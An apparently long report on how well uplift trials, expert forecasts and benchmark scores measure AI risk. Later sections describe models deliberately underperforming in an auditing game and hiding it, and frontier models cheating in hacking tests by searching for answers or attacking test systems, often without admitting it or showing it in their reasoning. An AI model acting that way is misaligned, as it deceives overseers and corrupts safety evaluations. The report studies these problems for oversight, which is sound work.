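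METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests. A dangerous model could be in use for months before a trial showed that its safeguards were too weak. METR therefore limits the proposal to models that a developer can still restrict after release, which excludes models that anybody can download.

### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when the work consists only of answering questions and writing code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding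 and design problems. Most of them worked on a single problem, either with AI or with only the internet.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, 41% to 31%, but scored lower on one about molecular biology, 25% to 33%.

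The comparison with experts is loose, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time". Only ten people took the written tests, and however many answers they gave, they can't represent everyone who might try to misuse a model.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, they scored 61% alone and 42% when novices used them. Many participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or overruled good ones. Tests of this kind and laboratory trials can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve.

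Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure may not fully support that conclusion, because it would include people who never prompted a refusal.

### Why the two results can differ

The choice of model can't explain much of the difference, because both studies used similar models from mid-2025. But the studies defined success differently. Participants in the computer study got credit for each correct answer, whereas those in the laboratory study had to complete three tasks in full and could fail because of a single persistent mistake. If AI raises the chance of getting each of ten steps right from 70% to 75%, the chance of getting all ten right doubles, but only from 3% to 6%. An increase that small would be hard to detect in a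 trial with 76 people in each group.

The computer tasks also came with the problem already stated, whereas people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. The usefulness of AI depends on what other resources people have, too. In one of the long computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and AI made no clear difference to the scores, which were 53% with it and 58% without. They suspect that models usually help partly by finding the right information, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task. In the laboratory, people without AI could watch videos of the techniques.

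*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. That seems right but incomplete, because the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found were in digital work too. The novices had to find a problem in a long project and describe it to the model in enough detail, which is harder than passing on a question written by an expert.

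*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Amazon that falls between these two extremes: non-experts planned an attack without carrying it out. Amazon recruited 527 people with little specialist training and assigned each a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some planned with an unreleased frontier model, some with only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

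For biology, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, above the 10% threshold that Gupta and colleagues had set. For chemistry, the share was 69%. However, the biology and chemistry plans did not improve enough on those of people with a search engine to count as material uplift. Only the radiological plans did. After the developer added safeguards, a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

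Gupta and colleagues had required an improvement to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. This strict standard guards against false alarms, but it would exclude a real benefit that appeared only in new plans. The grades also depend on specialists' opinions of whether a plan would work, because nobody could test one. The experiment therefore shows that expert-level answers don't necessarily make a user's plan much better, but not how likely the plans were to succeed.

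### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

AI could also increase danger by speeding up AI research, and developers have set capability thresholds for this. A trial by METR gives good reason to distrust staff estimates of how much time AI saves them, although asking staff is the simplest way to check for such a speedup.

METR studied experienced programmers working on open-source software between February and June 2025. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools than without them, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* reports that they nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

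The result applies to experienced people and the tools of early 2025. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would take the result as proof that AI tools are useless, even though its other research showed that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimates that programmers returning from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable signal of the current effect.

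METR's experiment required programmers to do some of their tasks without AI, which many no longer wanted to do. This could make the estimated saving too low. Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and saves the others nothing. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the experiment will find no saving, although the average across all programmers is 20%. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

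The same problem affects a developer that surveys its own staff. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, depends on how much a model helps its researchers. If employees say that AI saves them a third of their time and the true figure is nearer zero, the company may wrongly conclude that it has crossed the threshold. But a company that ignores such reports because of the 2025 trial could also miss a real acceleration. Even if every employee answers honestly, the company can't tell from the survey whether the acceleration is real.

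The biology studies also give reason for caution about people's own judgements. In the computer study, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident of an answer averaged only about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for those without AI. Instead of relying on its researchers' judgements, a developer could randomly assign which tasks they do with AI and compare the times, but only while they are still willing to work without it.

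### Auditors who could not find the underperforming models

In the experiments described so far, people tried to get the most out of a model. Overseers may also face a model that hides what it can do, which is called sandbagging. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors would notice this by setting two of its own teams against each other. One team trained five models, some of them to imitate sandbagging by underperforming on certain tests. The others hid no abilities and served as decoys. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. Because the first team knew the answers, the exercise could show whether the auditors were right, which is rarely possible with real models.

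In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the auditors tried ten methods but could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Methods that relied only on what a model wrote, such as reviewing test transcripts or trying to make the model admit to underperforming, had very little success. Methods that examined a model's internal activity did better at first but later raised false alarms, and the auditors lost confidence in them.

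Further training gave the most useful result. When the auditors trained a model on a single correct solution to a task from the test, its hidden ability returned in every case. But the same training sometimes improved models that had no hidden ability, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

Detecting deliberate underperformance matters less to an overseer who only needs to know what a model can do. The overseer can train the model and base the safeguards on the higher score, without knowing why the first score was low. But a model that deliberately underperforms may also deceive people in other ways, so the institute still considers detection important. The method also needs a correct solution to train on, which is hard to provide for an open-ended task such as a month of research, and outside testers often don't have the access needed to train a model.

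How far to trust a low score thus depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. If an audit comes back clean 90% of the time for an honest model and 20% of the time for a deceptive one, a clean result reduces that chance to about 2%. If it comes back clean equally often for both, the chance stays at 10%. In the institute's exercise, methods that use only a model's answers seem to have been close to this second case. A low score from these methods is reassuring only if there are other reasons to think the model isn't sandbagging, such as evidence about its propensities.

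The exercise may have been harder than detecting underperformance in practice, because the institute's team deliberately built the underperformance into its models. A model that developed this behavior on its own would probably have to reason about when to underperform and by how much, and auditors might detect that reasoning. In another respect the exercise may have been easier, because the auditors knew that some models might be underperforming and were looking for it. An evaluator running ordinary capability tests under time pressure may not look for it at all.

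## Forecasting surveys checked against outcomes

Experiments can measure what novices achieve with a model, but overseers often rely on surveys for questions that no trial can settle in time, such as how soon models will become dangerously capable and how likely an epidemic is. The participants are usually specialists in the subject or superforecasters, who are generalists who proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Enough of their forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to give some idea of how accurate they are. The biology surveys mainly cover people misusing models, while the broader surveys of AI risk also cover harm that a model causes by itself.

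### An exam result that came five years early

In the largest survey on AI and biological weapons, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

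The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked how this would change if AI models reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written exam on laboratory problems, by then, the median expert would raise the probability to 1.5% a year, or from one epidemic in about 330 years to one in 67. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

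Most participants did not expect models to match the best team on the test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, which developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Models had probably also reached a second level on the list, which was giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

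The two findings together don't show that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Somebody who thinks an achievement is many years away, and has to suppose that it comes next year, may imagine a world in which AI has advanced quickly at everything, including practical help in a laboratory. The exam result alone is weaker evidence of risk than such broad progress would be. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the same institute some time after August 2025, the median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the mark months earlier. Their definition was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The participants may not have heard about the exam result, or they may have thought it mattered less than the first group had expected.

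The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate for that world was 1.25% a year, lower than their estimate for a model that does well on a virology exam. This is odd, because people making the virus is surely stronger evidence of danger than a model answering virology questions. The difference is small, and a median from 46 people is imprecise, but the experts may not have distinguished much between different kinds of ability.

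The respondents' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that the best models stay proprietary and are protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. No outcome can yet confirm or refute the estimate, because both scenarios it compares are hypothetical. It also covers both measures together, so a developer can't use it to show that its own jailbreak protection is enough.

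### A trial result below most forecasts

Participants in the first survey underestimated how quickly models would improve. Those who forecast the Active Site trial, in which novices tried to do laboratory work with or without AI, made the opposite mistake. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

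| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the other two groups. The errors are too large to be bad luck, since even the superforecasters' median for the AI group was above 13%, which is about the highest true success rate consistent with the trial's result.

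The superforecasters came closest, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's success rate and everyone else's. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time if the groups really forecast alike. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same in just over three quarters of the samples. The order is therefore likely but far from certain, and it applies to only one trial.

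The virologists' largest mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Judging by the medians, they expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. Hong and colleagues' estimate, though imprecise, was also an increase of about a third, so the virologists may have judged what AI adds at least as well as the superforecasters did. An overseer who only wants to know the uplift has little reason to prefer either group.

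People changed their views of the wider danger only slightly after learning the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten were superforecasters and none was a virologist. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

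Such a small revision is reasonable. The trial used models from 2025, while the question was about 2028, and the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices. The forecasters' other answers suggest how much of the risk they attributed to novices. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If 50% succeeded with AI, the figure would be 1.3%. Both answers roughly fit a simple model in which novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, and the risk from them grows in proportion to their success rate. The model gives 0.7% in the first case (5 × 0.1% + 0.2%) and 1.2% in the second (10 × 0.1% + 0.2%). Under that model, a reassuring trial could remove at most a third of the risk.

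### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Overseers need to know how fast models will improve because safeguards take time to build. Most forecasts have been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, held in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects). Models improved faster than the forecasters expected, and experts had underestimated progress even more. The forecasters were too low again in a second contest, for 2023.

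A much larger tournament in 2022 gave a different ranking. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

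| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. How much this proves depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying each group's four probabilities gives the chance it assigned to the whole set. The experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But language models improved faster than expected, which probably raised all the scores together. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the experts' advantage is only between two and four to one.

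Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. An overseer with a panel of advisers can therefore easily improve accuracy by taking the median of their forecasts, and a trend line is a sensible check on the result.

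Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Digest, a website about developments in AI, collected predictions from 421 people about a year in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
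| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers later updated the starting figures. The largest mistake was on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used in Murray and colleagues' models of cybercrime. Epoch AI read some participants' explanations and found two likely causes. Some participants had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would attract scrutiny, so they may still have judged the models' abilities correctly.

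Since then, forecasts have again been mostly too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The gap between the 2026 forecast and the result was only about three problems. As a reader pointed out in a comment, the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast was about two correct answers and the result was five.

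In spring 2026, the same panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. At a success rate of 80%, the best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

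These early results probably exaggerate how often people underestimate progress. A model can exceed a forecast for the end of 2030 within weeks, but no one can be sure that a forecast was too high until the end of 2030. The first errors to appear will therefore nearly all be underestimates, even if the panel's errors are evenly balanced. The same applies to the virology exam. The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because all its benchmark questions had the same deadline. Its median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and very close on the other two.

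### Forecasting a rating instead of a danger

Participants in the AI Digest survey also predicted OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Medium to High during 2025, a 60% chance that it would raise cybersecurity from Low to Medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy. All three increases happened. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

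Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models can help people create such weapons. But a company may rate a model High as a precaution, because it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so the rating doesn't prove that the model provides that help. The rating also depends on how cautious the company is and how good its tests are. A forecaster could have been right that models would give novices little help, but wrong about how OpenAI would rate its models. The Active Site trial leaves that possibility open.

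A company can also change what its ratings mean. The survey used OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025. The new version dropped the persuasion category, so the forecast of a 40% chance of a High rating for persuasion could not be checked against an outcome. Parry and colleagues avoided these problems by asking about the success rate in a particular trial, which doesn't depend on anyone's policy.

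The survey's participants predicted benchmarks well but were least accurate about the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Threat estimates also depend on predicting human behaviour, such as how many people will try to misuse a model.

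### Analysts who have to defend their forecasts

Most participants in these surveys lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas intelligence analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and officials. The analysts' record is surprisingly good. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal versions of their reports, and two outside specialists later determined what had happened.

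The analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. For instance, the best correction was to read a forecast of 75% as about 90%, and one of 25% as about 10%. Corrections of this kind reduced the average gap to less than 5 points.

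Mandel and Barnes initially left out forecasts without a probability, as well as about a fifth of the others, which were too vague to judge as true or false. When they added either group back, treating forecasts without a probability as 50%, the Brier score stayed below 0.1. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts, about 2,000 of which could be scored. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that the analysts did well because their topics were easy.

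The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest this comes from having to answer to sceptical readers, who would remember a confident mistake. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of analysts who didn't have to answer to anyone. If they are right, an AI developer's safety team might also word its judgements cautiously, at least when its readers are sceptical and outsiders can see how those judgements turned out.

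The comparison has limits. The analysts forecast fairly common events, and most forecasts concerned the following year. Somebody who knew only the average frequency would have had a Brier score of 0.24, which implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened. Nobody has such a record for AI-assisted epidemics. Correcting for underconfidence would also be dangerous there, because on the analysts' scale the correction turns a stated 10% into zero. That does little harm if the question is whether two politicians will fall out, but an overseer who did the same with a 10% chance of a catastrophe would drop safeguards that the risk easily justifies. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own record before making any of their forecasts more extreme.

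Few intelligence organisations keep a scored record of their forecasts, but AI overseers could easily start one. A safety team could write down the probability that the next model will reach a given test score, or that outside testers will get past its filter within a month. Within a few years, the team would have dozens of scored forecasts. These would show whether it is habitually too confident about its safeguards, though not whether its estimate of a catastrophe was right.

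### Risk forecasts that nobody can score yet

The most recent forecasts of large-scale harm cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031.

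The panel also estimated the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1% and 10%.

Another group of specialists is far more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, with discussion between rounds. If organisations add no new safeguards, these experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for each of 18 risks. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities in AI systems is 21.5%. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

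The institute's panel gives about a 16% chance (a quarter of 62%) that an event causing as few as 50 deaths, or the same financial loss, will happen by 2031. The other group gives a higher chance, 21.5%, to the most likely of its 18 risks alone. If those risks were independent, the second group's answers would imply a chance of more than 85% that at least one leads to catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, but it can't be less than 21.5%.

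Some of the difference may come from the harms each survey covers and how it summarises the answers. Saeri and colleagues include harms that are hard to measure, such as the loss of democratic norms, and they report means, while the institute reports medians. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking risks than for deciding how much to spend on a safeguard.

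A few forecasts by the institute's panel can soon be checked. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses quickly. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, which shows how much a result can depend on the question's wording.

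### Knowledge, skill and self-selection

Experts do not seem to forecast their own field consistently better than superforecasters do. They did better on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and worse in Steinhardt's contest, and the virologists came last on the Active Site trial. This may be because experts expect more to happen in their own field, which makes them look accurate when a lot does happen. The tournament's climate questions fit this explanation well. For the cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'.

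Steinhardt's contest is an exception to this tendency, since the experts there expected less progress than the forecasters did. The tendency may also be changing. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. An overseer who always trusted experts to foresee progress would have been wrong at least once, and so would one who always trusted superforecasters to resist hype. There are too few independent outcomes to rank the two groups firmly.

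A record of accurate forecasting appears to help mainly in comparison with the public. In the tournament, superforecasters were much more accurate than the public but about as accurate as experts. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whom to believe about catastrophes, since in the tournament it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. The forecasters who predicted the Active Site trial most accurately gave a somewhat lower risk of a major outbreak than the full group, but there were only 15 of them and their answers varied widely.

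Self-selection could matter more than either, and it is the hardest to measure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 specialists put a risk at 10% and the other 800 put it at 1%. If half of the worried specialists answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 100 answers of 10% and 80 of 1%. Even if everyone answers honestly and carefully, the median will be 10%, while four fifths of the field put the risk at 1%.

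The AI Digest survey drew its volunteers mainly from social media and a newsletter, and their views were unusual. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a chance of more than 10% that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Yet their benchmark forecasts for the next 12 months were mostly close, and those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The benchmark results don't show whether the participants are right about extinction.

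The institute recruited some of the experts for its biorisk survey at workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already worry about the subject. It chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments, and their answers were similar to the experts'. This makes it less likely that recruitment alone produced the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, although superforecasters who agree to answer questions about bioweapons may also be unusually worried. To measure the effect of recruitment directly, researchers could choose specialists at random, pay them enough that nearly all answer, and compare their estimates with those of volunteers.

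## Test records of frontier models: capability scores that come out too low or too high

A safety team with only days to judge a new model relies mainly on test scores, because laboratory trials take months and surveys measure opinion. Evaluators have documented scores that were too low and scores that were too high. Capability tests mostly assess what a person could do by misusing the model, while propensity tests assess how the model itself tends to behave.

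### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like games whose rules the player has to discover. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs this and other reasoning tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that is the same for every company, and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

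The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The higher score matters more for estimating the threat, because a criminal would use whatever software works best. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% would have greatly underestimated what the model could do, and couldn't have known this from the result.

Computing time has a similar effect. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. To measure trends in hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a model only 2.5 million tokens per task. It allows up to 100 million in larger simulated attacks, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance would probably still improve with more tokens, especially for recent models.

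A cap can therefore distort estimates of how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are, as AISI found when it raised the caps. Suppose an older model solves 20% of the tasks with a cap and 25% without one, while a newer model solves 40% with a cap and 70% without one. The newer model leads by 20 points with the cap and 45 without it. AISI keeps the cap in its trend measurements because it makes models comparable over time, and because the latest models solve so many tasks without it that the institute can't calculate a trend. Overseers therefore need separate tests to find the most a model can do and to measure how fast models are improving.

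Thorough elicitation also creates problems. In one exercise of 122 runs, AISI switched off the developers' filters and gave the models internet access, because a capable attacker would have it too. But a model with internet access can look up a task's solution or act against real targets, as some agents did in that exercise.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a software problem and the program's code. The model writes a repair without seeing the automated checks that test whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. For example, a check might require a function name that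 the description never mentions.

The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, about 82 of which are known to be faulty. A model that always wrote correct code but never guessed the hidden requirements would score about 84%. These faults may therefore explain part of the AI Digest forecasters' apparent overestimate for 2025.

Faulty checks do the most damage when models solve nearly all the problems. Suppose the checks reject a sixth of correct solutions. If two models really solve 50% and 60% of the problems, their scores will still differ visibly. If they solve 95% and 99%, they will score about 79% and 83%, and an overseer may conclude that both still fail at about a fifth of ordinary programming work.

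### Tasks too short for the model

METR's time horizon, in this case for a 50% success rate, has a different limit. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

*odds of success = (h / t)^k*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If *k* is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 for tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

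Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly all the tasks, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 100. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Quoting the result as 16 hours, without "at least", could therefore understate the model's capability.

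AISI had the same difficulty with its hacking tests. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five every time with the cap, and the sixth every time without it.

Six tasks are also too few to rule out an overestimate. A model that can complete 80% of all tasks of that length would complete all six tasks in a random sample about 26% of the time. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder for models, which would lower the estimates. It timed human experts on just over a third of the whole set and relies on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take.

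### Models that cheat

A score is too high if a model reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the task's limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models.

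| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere between about 11% and 17%, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The rates are also minimums, because a language model searched for the cases and may have missed some.

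Many of these cheating attempts would have failed. AISI staff also read the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated one, though they could have missed kinds of cheating they don't recognise.

Undetected cheating would matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 12% of runs, all of which it would otherwise have failed. This would raise a score of 50% to 62%, and a score of 2% to 14%. In the second case, an overseer may conclude that the model has gained an ability it doesn't have. Models may also cheat more often on hard tasks. In one of AISI's most persistent cases, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's own test systems from an outside service.

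Evaluators cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the models, which did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning helps only somewhat. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Evaluators therefore have to check what the models did. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, so it can at least correct past scores.

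### One model with three time horizons

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes four honestly, fails three, and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the three cheating runs are excluded, it is about 57%, or odds of 4 to 3. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. With *k* equal to 1, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds, which gives about 11, 21 or 37 hours. METR's real figures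 were even further apart.

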